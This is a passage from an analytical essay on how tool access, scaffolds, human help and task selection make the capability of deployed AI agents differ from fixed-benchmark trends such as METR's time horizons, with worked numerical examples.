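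How much a second tool helped depended heavily on the site. On GitLab, which had 988 API functions, the API agent scored 43.9%, and adding a browser raised this only to 44.4%. On Reddit, the browser agent scored 10.4%, the API agent 18.9% and the agent with both 51.9%. Even if the first two agents had succeeded at entirely different tasks, they would have covered only 29.3% between them, so some tasks probably needed both tools. On a shop's administration site, for example, no API function could delete a review, and finding the right product by browsing took too many steps. The agent with both tools found the product through the API and deleted its bad reviews in the browser.

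Song and colleagues used only one model, so they could not test whether a stronger one would gain more. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) makes that comparison, although with small models. Liu tested all 32 combinations of five common scaffold components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The main tests ran two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The tools let the model search for a page, look up a word in it and submit an answer.

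Averaging Liu's results separately over the 16 combinations with tools and the 16 without gives a small grid. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.043 | 0.204 | 0.16 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.087 | 0.402 | 0.32 | 4.6 |

The larger model gained twice as much from the tools, but the ratios are almost identical, as the product predicts. The match is weaker if the other components are left out and the bare model is compared only with the model plus tools, which gives ratios of 6.0 and 3.7. Each combination also had only one run of 100 questions. Liu points out that removing the tools also removed the command for submitting an answer, which partly explains the low scores without them. That is a flaw in a study of how useful search is,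 but it makes the tools here unusually close to access in the strict sense, since a model could hardly succeed without them.

### Scaffolds that suit particular models

A scaffold can make a large difference to one model and none to another. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than one scaffold on several benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

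The clearest grid comes from one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers and answer questions about the results. Kapoor and colleagues had used CORE-Agent, a scaffold built for this benchmark. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then ran four Claude models in Claude Code. The leaderboard's team published the comparison in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025):

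| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

The newer Opus model scored nine points lower than the older one in CORE-Agent but 36 points higher in Claude Code, so the effect of changing models differed by about 45 points between the two scaffolds. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, and most combinations of model and scaffold were run only once. But even if the results were independent, the standard error would be about 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

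The grid has other weaknesses. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a high reasoning setting for both Sonnet models' CORE-Agent scores but not for the Claude Code scores. The team also found grading errors and, after checking Opus 4.5's answers by hand, raised its score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. It published no such correction for the other cells, so the uncorrected 78% is the right figure for the comparison.

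The team suggested two explanations. Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. The second would explain why Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor in CORE-Agent. It would also mean that part of the 36-point gain came from no longer using those instructions, so that part would not show an advantage of Claude Code over other sensible alternatives.

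METR's results support that reading. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the same Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct, a very simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in about half (50.7%) of METR's bootstrap samples. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled the amount of text Opus 4.5 could process in Claude Code, to check that the limit was not holding it back, and the time horizon barely changed.

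The error bars are wide enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction. METR also notes that people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively, whereas its tests run with no one to answer the agent. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its work by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay criticising the time-horizon chart, argues that much of the recent improvement in real use came from Claude Code and Codex. METR's comparison makes that less likely for long tasks that an agent does alone, but it does not test work in which a person steps in every few minutes.

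There is little evidence on current models. In a leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of 101 tasks in building financial spreadsheets when it ran in Codex, and 7.9% in ChatGPT. That is 16 tasks against eight, so the difference could be due to chance. Other current rankings cannot separate the effects of models and tools. For example, the leading entries on a Snorkel AI test of code quality pair OpenAI's models with Codex and Anthropic's with Claude Code.

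Another way to change a scaffold is to add agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks. They kept the tools and the total computing budget the same. On a finance benchmark, the average success rate rose from 35% for one agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator, because the agents could research filings, news and operations in parallel. On SWE-bench Verified, where one agent already succeeded 52% of the time, every kind of team did slightly worse.

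Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, which would mean that teamwork compensates for weak individual agents. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. On Terminal-Bench, a coordinated team did worse than a single agent even though the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. The interaction between single-agent success and team size is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Whether a task splits into independent parts seems to matter at least as much as how good the model is.

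The same study estimated an interaction between model capability and the number of tools. The estimate was slightly negative, which would mean that stronger models gain less from additional tools, but its 95% interval included zero. The number of tools varied only between benchmarks, from 2 for terminal tasks to 16 for office tasks, so the estimate also reflects every other difference between the benchmarks. It is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a firm gave its agent more tools for the same work.

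### How extra tools and components get in the way

Adding a tool can lower an agent's success on tasks it could already do. Suppose new tools raise access from 50% to 55%, but the longer list makes the model err more often, and p falls from 70% to 60%. D then falls from 35% to 33%.

Giving a model too many tools can lower its success rate. Jia and colleagues normally showed the model only the tools for the application it was using. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Among tasks that tools could speed up, the share it completed using a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. It still did much better with the full list than with no tools, when its success rate was 7.4%. Tang and colleagues saw a similar drop with a 2026 model, so better models have probably not solved the problem.

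Filtering is the usual remedy. For websites with more than 100 API functions, Song and colleagues first gave the model a one-line summary of each function and let it request full instructions for the ones it wanted. The gains reported from both experiments therefore come from agents that had help choosing tools. It is less clear how well filtering works with thousands of tools, since earlier MCP benchmarks typically used only about ten servers, according to *LiveMCPBench* (2025).

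Poor descriptions are a separate problem, because a model may pick the right function and still call it incorrectly. Errors in calling APIs accounted for 11 failures in Song and colleagues' sample of 100 tasks. The API agent did best on the two sites with the best documentation, but those sites also had the most complete APIs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of documentation. Isolating that effect would require rewriting the descriptions without changing the functions. When Jia and colleagues shuffled the order of the descriptions, Gemini's score rose by about two points, but all of the improvement came from tasks where the tools offered no advantage, so it may well have been chance.

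Components of a scaffold can also interfere with each other. In Liu's experiment, the smaller Llama model scored 0.233 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten runs. The other four components were mostly extra instructions, such as to plan before each action or review progress after it. On a set of school mathematics problems, the best combination (tools, structured reasoning and reflection) got 43% right, compared with 24% for all five components and 22% for tools alone.

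The interference weakened in larger models:

| Model | Tools alone | All five components | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (one run) | 0.284 | 0.210 | 0.284 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (one run) | 0.369 | 0.372 | 0.441 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (one run) | 0.396 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

Adding reflection to tools lowered the smaller Llama model's score by 0.07 and raised the larger one's by the same amount. The extra components made no measurable difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. The "best combination" column exaggerates the interference, since the highest of many noisy scores will usually beat any particular one by luck. Liu tested only eight combinations with Haiku. The ten-run result for the smaller Llama model is more reliable. The trend across the three models is plausible but comes from models that were small or old even when Liu published.

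Finally, a model may leave a useful tool unused. Qian and colleagues let nine models that can process images try out actions in a simulator before taking them. For tasks such as navigating a room or pushing boxes in a puzzle, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models still used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and most did slightly worse on average when it was available. The GPT-5 models were the exception. Among OpenAI's models, the larger ones used the simulator less often than the smaller ones. Qian and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model that can already predict the result of a move also has less need for the simulator.

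Song and colleagues asked an agent with both a browser and APIs to find the email address of a project's most active contributor. A single API request would have returned the address, but the agent clicked through the website until it ran out of steps. Their agent with only the API succeeded.

Such cases may be less common than the headline figures suggest. Jia and colleagues describe their models as reluctant to use tools because the highest "tool invocation rate" was only 36.3%, for Claude 4 Sonnet. But a task counts towards this rate only if the model completed it, and Claude completed just 43.3% of tasks. In about 84% of those, it had made the choice between tools and screen that the reviewers considered right. This definition also helps to explain Jia and colleagues' finding that models with higher rates were more accurate. Failed tool calls are clearly common, though. Kapoor and colleagues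 found at least one in almost every run, including successful runs, on two of the three benchmarks they examined for this.

### Complements, then substitutes

Tool access and model competence are complements when a task cannot be done without the tool. In this case, the product of access and competence fits Liu's grid well, though the grid covers old models and few questions. When the tool only makes it quicker or easier to do something the agent can already do, access and competence probably change from complements to substitutes as models improve.

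A simple illustration shows why. Suppose that a task is always easier with a tool than on the screen, by two units of log-odds, and that a model gradually improves at both:

| Stage | Screen only | With the tool | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2% | 12% | 10 | 6.6 |
| Middling model | 27% | 73% | 46 | 2.7 |
| Strong model | 88% | 98% | 10 | 1.1 |

The gain in percentage points rises and then falls, while the ratio falls throughout. The results from OSWorld-MCP roughly fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL gains little, Gemini and o3 gain a lot, and Claude gains little. But these results come from different companies' models at one point in time, and nobody has followed a single series of models through all three stages.

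Each stage in the table is three units of log-odds from the next. With the slope of 0.56 estimated for GPT-5 and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, models would advance one stage in about 19 months. Jia and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the ratios they measured may already be badly out of date. The studies by Kapoor, Kim and their colleagues, and METR's scaffold comparison, also used models that developers have since replaced. Their finding that the best scaffold depends on the model is more likely to last than the size of any gain they measured.

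A forecaster can still use the product by counting a tool towards access only if the agent can't do the task without it, and counting the effect of tools that only offer a quicker route as part of p. In the firm's case, the payment system would count towards access, but a ledger tool would not if the agent can already read the ledger in a browser. Competence then depends partly on the tools, so p has to come from a test with the same routes that the firm's agent will have.

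## Why fixed-environment trends can understate deployed capability

A benchmark score measures a model at the time of testing, with the tools and instructions that the testers chose. People then use the model for months with newer scaffolds, their own records and someone available to correct it, so deployed agents may complete more tasks than the score suggests. As with tool access, if these conditions multiply every model's results by the same factor, they change only the level of deployed capability, but if their effect gets stronger or weaker over time, they also change its growth rate.

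### Improvements after training

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that developers apply after a model's main training run. It sorts these techniques into five types: teaching the model to use tools, changing its prompts, adding a scaffold, choosing among several candidate answers, and producing better data for fine-tuning (a short round of extra training).

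Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues convert each one into the extra training compute (computing work) that would have produced the same improvement. They start with the performance of a model trained with compute C, then measure it again with the technique added. Next they estimate C′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score. The last step is a division:

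compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Tool access therefore improved Toolformer's results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

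| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Five tools | over 20 | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT | A web browser for answering questions | over 13 | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| LATS | A scaffold that explores several courses of action | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
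| Verification | A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues took these results from other papers instead of running experiments, so most of the figures are lower bounds or rough estimates. One of their formulas gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, and they consider some of its results implausible. The gains are also narrow. A calculator helps a small model with arithmetic, whereas 20 times more training compute would probably help it with nearly everything.

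Gundlach, Brown and colleagues updated this work in 2026 with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on 18 models. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given performance level about tenfold a year, so the largest gain from changing scaffolds equals roughly two years of such progress. However, most of their comparisons set a scaffold designed for one benchmark against a single general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffolds may not work as well elsewhere, and a different baseline would have given different gains. They also cannot tell from their data whether scaffolds have improved over time.

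A model's performance can keep improving as other models build scaffolds for it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini built a scaffold for itself, which raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 without retraining. Stronger models built better scaffolds for it. A firm that runs a cheap older model may therefore benefit from a new frontier model without switching to it.

It is harder to establish how much a single test misses. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that one model solved 147 issues with the best of five human-designed scaffolds, and 184 with at least one of the five. Some of the extra 37 may be luck, since five runs with the same scaffold would also solve more issues between them than one run. To get this gain, a firm would also need to know in advance which scaffold suits which issue.

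Suppose that scaffolds and tools added after release always double a model's time horizon. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues reported, deployed agents would be 3.6 months ahead of the benchmark trend and would improve at the same rate. If the gain instead grew from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2 over a year, the deployed horizon would double every 3.2 months. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helped bigger models more, which would speed up growth in this way, but they did not try to measure the effect.

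METR's trend already includes the scaffolds that existed when it tested each model, so only later improvements count as missing.

### Private data and specialised tools

A deployed agent may have a firm's records, logins and in-house tools that a public benchmark can't include. A test that withholds useful tools can greatly understate the level of an agent's capability. In OSWorld-MCP, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate almost tripled when the model could use tools as well as the screen.

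METR's tests supply everything each task needs, so extra tools make less difference to the results. Private data can still matter because it contains context. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. In the earlier example of a supplier's query, GPT-5's estimated success rate was 78% based on the bookkeeper's time and 48% based on a newcomer's. An agent that can search several years of correspondence with the supplier may close some of that 30-point gap.

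This raises the level of deployed capability, but it adds to growth only while firms are connecting more of their records or tools. Little direct evidence shows how large either effect is, because measuring it would require running the same agent on a firm's real work with and without access to the firm's records.

### Help from people

In a benchmark, an agent usually attempts a task without feedback, whereas a person at work can look at a draft, point out a mistake and ask for another attempt. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) compared a million conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 with a million requests that customers' software sent to Claude through Anthropic's API. Claude judged whether each attempt had succeeded and estimated how long the task would take a person.

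Through the API, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to about 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A line through the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and Appel and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours.

The API data contain only single requests and replies, but a conversation on Claude.ai can continue for many turns. Appel and colleagues suggest that users in effect break a complex task into steps and correct Claude after each one.

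A simple calculation suggests that most of the benefit of splitting a long job into pieces comes from having a person correct the failures. A model with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.56 would complete 25% of 16-hour tasks and 64% of two-hour tasks. If a 16-hour job were split into eight independent two-hour pieces and nobody checked them, the model would get all eight right only 3% of the time. If a person checks every piece and redoes the failures, the model does about five of the eight and the whole job gets finished.

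Cotra notes that by early 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. Cotra thinks that agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, and that most long projects are easier to divide than short ones. But Cotra also estimates that splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. The browser and compiler are also successes that people chose to publicise. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.4, METR's formula would give a success rate of about 13% even for a two-month project, so a few successes do not contradict the formula.

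Human help raises an agent's success rate in deployment but can make it grow more slowly than on the benchmark. Suppose a person fixes 40% of the tasks that a model would otherwise fail. A model that succeeds 50% of the time alone then succeeds 70% of the time with help, and a later model that succeeds 90% of the time alone reaches 94%. The success rate grows by a factor of 1.8 on the benchmark but only 1.3 in deployment, because the better model leaves fewer failures for the person to fix.

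Deployed capability could grow faster than fixed-environment trends suggest if people become better at directing agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

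These comparisons allow for differences in the type and value of the work, but Claude inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user may look more knowledgeable because the session went smoothly. In a March report, Anthropic (2026) also found that more experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed. If practice is the reason, deployed capability could grow with no change in the model, until most users have learned what they need.

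### How users choose tasks

The gap between 19 hours on Claude.ai and two hours in METR's tests does not measure the effect of human help, because METR assigns the same tasks to every model while users choose tasks they expect Claude to do well. Appel and colleagues warn that this selection can make observed success higher than it would be across all possible tasks.

Suppose an agent would succeed at 80% of the easier half of a firm's tasks and 30% of the harder half, an average of 55%. Staff give the agent 90% of the easier half but only 30% of the harder half, so the success rate in the usage data is 68%. A new model raises the two success rates to 90% and 50%, an average of 70%. Staff still give it 90% of the easier half but now also give it 80% of the harder half, so the observed rate rises only to 71%. In this example, the usage data overstate the agent's capability and reflect little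 of its growth.

Users seem to respond in this way. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% in seven months. The price estimates are coarse, but the increase appeared in most kinds of work.

Selection may also explain why success falls so slowly with task length in the usage data, since users may bring a long task only when it looks unusually easy. If the shorter API tasks averaged half an hour and the longer ones seven hours, the figures from Appel and colleagues would imply a slope of about 0.16, compared with 0.54 to 0.69 for the models in METR's 2025 paper. Errors in Claude's estimates of task length would also reduce the slope. A forecaster should therefore not add the 3.5-hour or 19-hour figure to METR's chart as a data point.

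### Step changes in access

Benchmark trends look smooth partly because developers release models often. But a single firm's agent can have its tool access change in a day, especially when it gets a general-purpose tool.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) includes an example of a jump in tool access. Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, described in June 2025, the agent could search the web. In the second, described that December, it could also use a browser to check prices and delivery information by itself on many suppliers' sites, without a separate integration for each. Anthropic still withheld any means of payment, so the agent had to ask a person before buying anything.

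Suppose a browser raises the share of a firm's tasks that a model can attempt from 30% to 60% in a week, and the model succeeds at 70% of the tasks it can attempt. Deployed capability doubles from 21% to 42%, while the model's benchmark score stays the same. This is a lasting but one-time gain. Access cannot double again the next year, because that would mean the model could attempt 120% of the firm's tasks.

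Steps like this become smoother when a forecast averages over many firms. If each firm's access rises from 20% to 60% in a single step, but the dates of those steps are spread evenly over two years, average access rises by about 1.7 percentage points a month. The average shows a visible step only if many firms gain access together, as they might when the maker of a popular AI product turns on a new connection for all its customers.

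### Model and tools changing together

Project Vend also shows how hard it can be to find the cause of an improvement. The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic blamed the failures partly on how it had set up the agent and partly on the model's limited intelligence, and expected progress on both. By the end of the second phase, losing weeks had become rare.

By then Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent had gained the browser, a database of customers and orders, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic had also rewritten the agent's instructions, added a second agent as its manager and a third to design merchandise, and opened shops in New York and London. Staff had begun to tire of pressing the agent for discounts, which made them easier customers. Anthropic changed the set-up throughout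 and says there was no clean break between the phases.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before it made an offer. That seems plausible, since the agent had previously quoted prices that were too low, but a better model might have learned to check without the instruction. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the fall in discounts alone would give a misleading picture of the manager's effect. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

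Separating the effects of the model and the tools would have required at least two more shops, one with the old model and the new tools and the other with the new model and the old tools. Suppose the original shop handled 20% of orders properly and the final one 60%. The old model with the new tools might have handled 25%, in which case most of the improvement could have come from the model, or 55%, in which case most of it could have come from the tools. The before-and-after comparison fits both.

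When a product launch changes both the model and its scaffold, users' impressions cannot show which change made the difference. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites the excitement over Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which many users called a step change, as evidence that scaffolds matter. But Anthropic released the model alongside a major update to Claude Code.

### Whether later models absorb the gains

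These advantages may be temporary. Developers once had to prompt models to reason step by step, and now train them to do it. If later models learn to plan, check their work and manage long tasks without scaffolds, the benchmark trend will catch up with what the best scaffolds already made possible.

While benchmark results catch up with deployed capability, they will overstate its growth. Suppose a model has an eight-hour horizon in a test and a 16-hour horizon with the best scaffold. Its successor reaches 24 hours in the test and gains nothing from the scaffold. The horizon measured by the benchmark triples, but the horizon available to users grows by only half.

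METR's scaffold comparisons support the objection for software tasks that agents do alone. METR (2026) found no clear advantage for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or Codex with GPT-5. It also mentions earlier experiments with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, none of which showed major improvements over METR's own scaffolds. On tasks like METR's, switching to scaffolds like these would therefore probably not reveal much more capability.

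Results on other tasks are less favourable to the objection. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 23 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, and between 4 and 13 points for the three strongest models. On the harder questions, however, Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger gap (28 points, excluding attempts affected by a software fault) than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 (22 points).

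The size of these gaps is uncertain. If the faulty attempts are counted as failures, the gap for Opus is only 14 points. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty had missing runs. The simplest scaffold also used a different web tool from the other two, so part of the difference comes from tools. GPT-5.5's gap was only 6 points on the harder questions, which suggests that a model's family matters as well as its strength. Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, although extended reasoning might replace some of what a planning scaffold does.

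Even so, the difference between easy and hard questions makes sense. Once a model can do a task reliably, a scaffold adds little, but by then people are giving models harder tasks. Models can therefore absorb the gains from scaffolds on any fixed set of tasks while scaffolds continue to help with the hardest work of the day.

A more recent paper, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), found that some of the advantage remains. It compared two nearly identical prompts for an agent that ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A small general change to the prompt improved results in environments other than the one that had motivated it, but the agent also used more tokens. The experiment could not show whether the new prompt helped the model use its information better or just made it do more work. Gundlach and colleagues think future models might build whatever tools they need, but expect scaffolds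 to stay important. Nobody appears to have tested a single model repeatedly for a year or more after its release, which would show how quickly the gains accumulate.

Fast progress in models also limits how long a scaffold's advantage matters. If horizons double every 3.6 months, waiting six months for a better model multiplies the horizon by about 3.2, more than a scaffold that doubles it. The firm can also combine the scaffold with the better model.

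Absorption has much less effect on access. A stronger model can sometimes manage without a dedicated tool, but training cannot give it the password to a firm's bank account. At current rates of progress, a forecaster could reasonably treat a one-off scaffold gain as a head start of a few months, but they should forecast access separately.

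## Why fixed-environment trends can overstate deployed capability

A benchmark can also overstate what agents do at work. Models may perform worse on real tasks than on test tasks, agents may lack tools or permissions, and people may keep for themselves tasks that an agent could do. This last factor reduces the work that agents finish but does not change deployed capability, D.

Suppose a model passes 80% of a benchmark's finance tasks (the numbers are invented). A firm's own tasks are messier, and the model would complete only 50% of them even with every tool. The agent has the access it needs for 60% of the tasks, so if access and competence are unrelated, D is 30%. Staff hand over half of the tasks the agent could complete, so it finishes 15% of the firm's tasks. The benchmark score overstates D by a factor of 2.7 and the share of tasks finished by a factor of 5.3. Someone who sees only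 the 15% cannot tell whether the firm needs a better model, another integration or more trust in its current agent.

### How test tasks differ from work

METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored automatically. *Against the METR graph*, Witkin's critique of the time-horizon chart, quotes five differences from real work that Kwa and colleagues listed in their own paper. Automatic scoring favours tasks with a clear right answer. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require economical use of a scarce resource, and few punish a single mistake. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

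Paying an invoice can differ from the tests in several of these ways. The supplier may send a corrected bill while the agent is working, a payment to the wrong account may be hard to recover, and the right amount may depend on a discount the finance manager agreed to by phone.

Kwa and colleagues turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task of a minute or longer on them. On the messiest half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result. But success rates also depend on how long the tasks are, so we can't tell from the 30% figure how much of the difficulty came from messiness. The figure is also old, from when the best horizon was about an hour.

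Missing context is probably a bigger problem in offices than in tests. A 2025 Epoch AI essay discusses why people still write their own emails when models can write fluent ones in seconds. Its author reviewed some recent emails and found that a model could not have answered them because it did not know the author's schedule, what the author had discussed with someone earlier, or whether the author wanted a job on offer. A firm can give an agent access to a calendar but not to a conversation that nobody recorded, so the agent will still be unable to do some tasks however many tools it has.

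Automatic grading also affects how well models do because, as an author writing for METR points out, developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. To keep a gradable test from overstating real performance, METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than those developers train on, which is hard. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which may favour the kinds of work where progress is fastest.

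Some models may have seen solutions to the test tasks during training. According to Witkin, about 34% of the tasks in HCAST had public solutions, and HCAST supplied 97 of METR's original 170 tasks. Memorising a solution raises a model's score on the test but doesn't make it better at a firm's private work. Nobody has shown how much this raised METR's published time horizons.

Passing an automatic test is also easier than producing work that a colleague will accept. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a March 2026 note that found project maintainers would not merge many of the code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. The tests check whether the code runs correctly, but maintainers also need to be able to read it and keep it working.

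### Differences between kinds of work

A time horizon measured on software is a poor guide to the horizon for other work. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and reasoning. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks behind this estimate, had traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But poor clicking may not fully explain the gap, because agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure. METR was also very uncertain about the OSWorld estimate because it had only overall scores, not results for individual tasks.

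The gap matters for access because a browser often reaches systems that have no dedicated integration. Suppose a firm's agent has integrations for 30% of its tasks and succeeds at 80% of those, so D is 24%. Adding a browser lets the agent attempt another 30% of its tasks, but it succeeds at only 40% of these because it has to work through the screen. D rises to 36%, while a forecaster who assumed the 80% success rate would expect 48%.

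Time horizons measured in one domain can mislead about ability in others. Epoch AI cites Tamay Besiroglu, who calculated that a similar analysis of chess would have given programs in the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Those programs could not have written a short letter. Self-driving differs from software in both its level and its rate of progress. METR estimated that the horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about once every 20 months. None of the benchmarks tests the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

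METR's tests also left out work that depends on judgment until the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

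These failures probably reflect low competence rather than missing tools, since designing a test mainly takes ideas. Models are likely weak here because developers find it harder to train them on tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. But a score of zero doesn't show whether models are improving, because hopeless designs last year and nearly good enough designs this year would both score zero. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks.

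### Results inside AI companies

AI companies now publish some figures on the tasks their researchers give to agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gave more detail in November. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A team that mostly monitors training would therefore find agents far more capable than a team at the same company that writes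 inference code would.

Under METR's formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon and a slope between 0.4 and 0.56 should complete 78% to 86% of three-hour tasks. A success rate of 46% corresponds to a horizon of about 2.4 hours, 11 times shorter. The comparison is rough because the 27-hour horizon belongs to the best public model in METR's tests, and OpenAI's researchers may have used other models. They also chose which tasks to hand over.

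The gap is larger at an 80% success rate. In Naam's comparison, benchmark-based horizons were 33 times in-house horizons at OpenAI and 41 times at Google for the same models. The best model available on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of only 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. OpenAI's ratio is therefore 33 or 133, depending on which model is used for the comparison.

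Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to this comparison, and they could matter a good deal. Test designers normally remove tasks nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that does not exist. If 10% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would need to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its measured 80% horizon would be two to three times too short. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible tasks, so the factor of 11 is probably a better guide to the gap than the factor of 33 or 133.

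### Tasks that need high reliability

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so it is too unreliable for many jobs of that length. How much reliability a task needs depends on how bad a failure would be and how much effort it takes to check the work.

Suppose the agent saves the firm $10 of a bookkeeper's time on each invoice, and a wrong payment costs $500 to sort out. If nobody checks the payments, the agent is worth using only if it fails less than 10/500 of the time, which means a success rate above 98%. If the bookkeeper can instead spot any mistake with a $2 check of each payment and redo the failures for $10 each, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 20%. The reliability the agent needs for the same job may therefore vary widely between offices, depending on how its work is checked.

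Rearranging METR's formula gives the longest task that a model completes at a required success rate q:

L = H / 2^(ln(q/(1 − q))/b)

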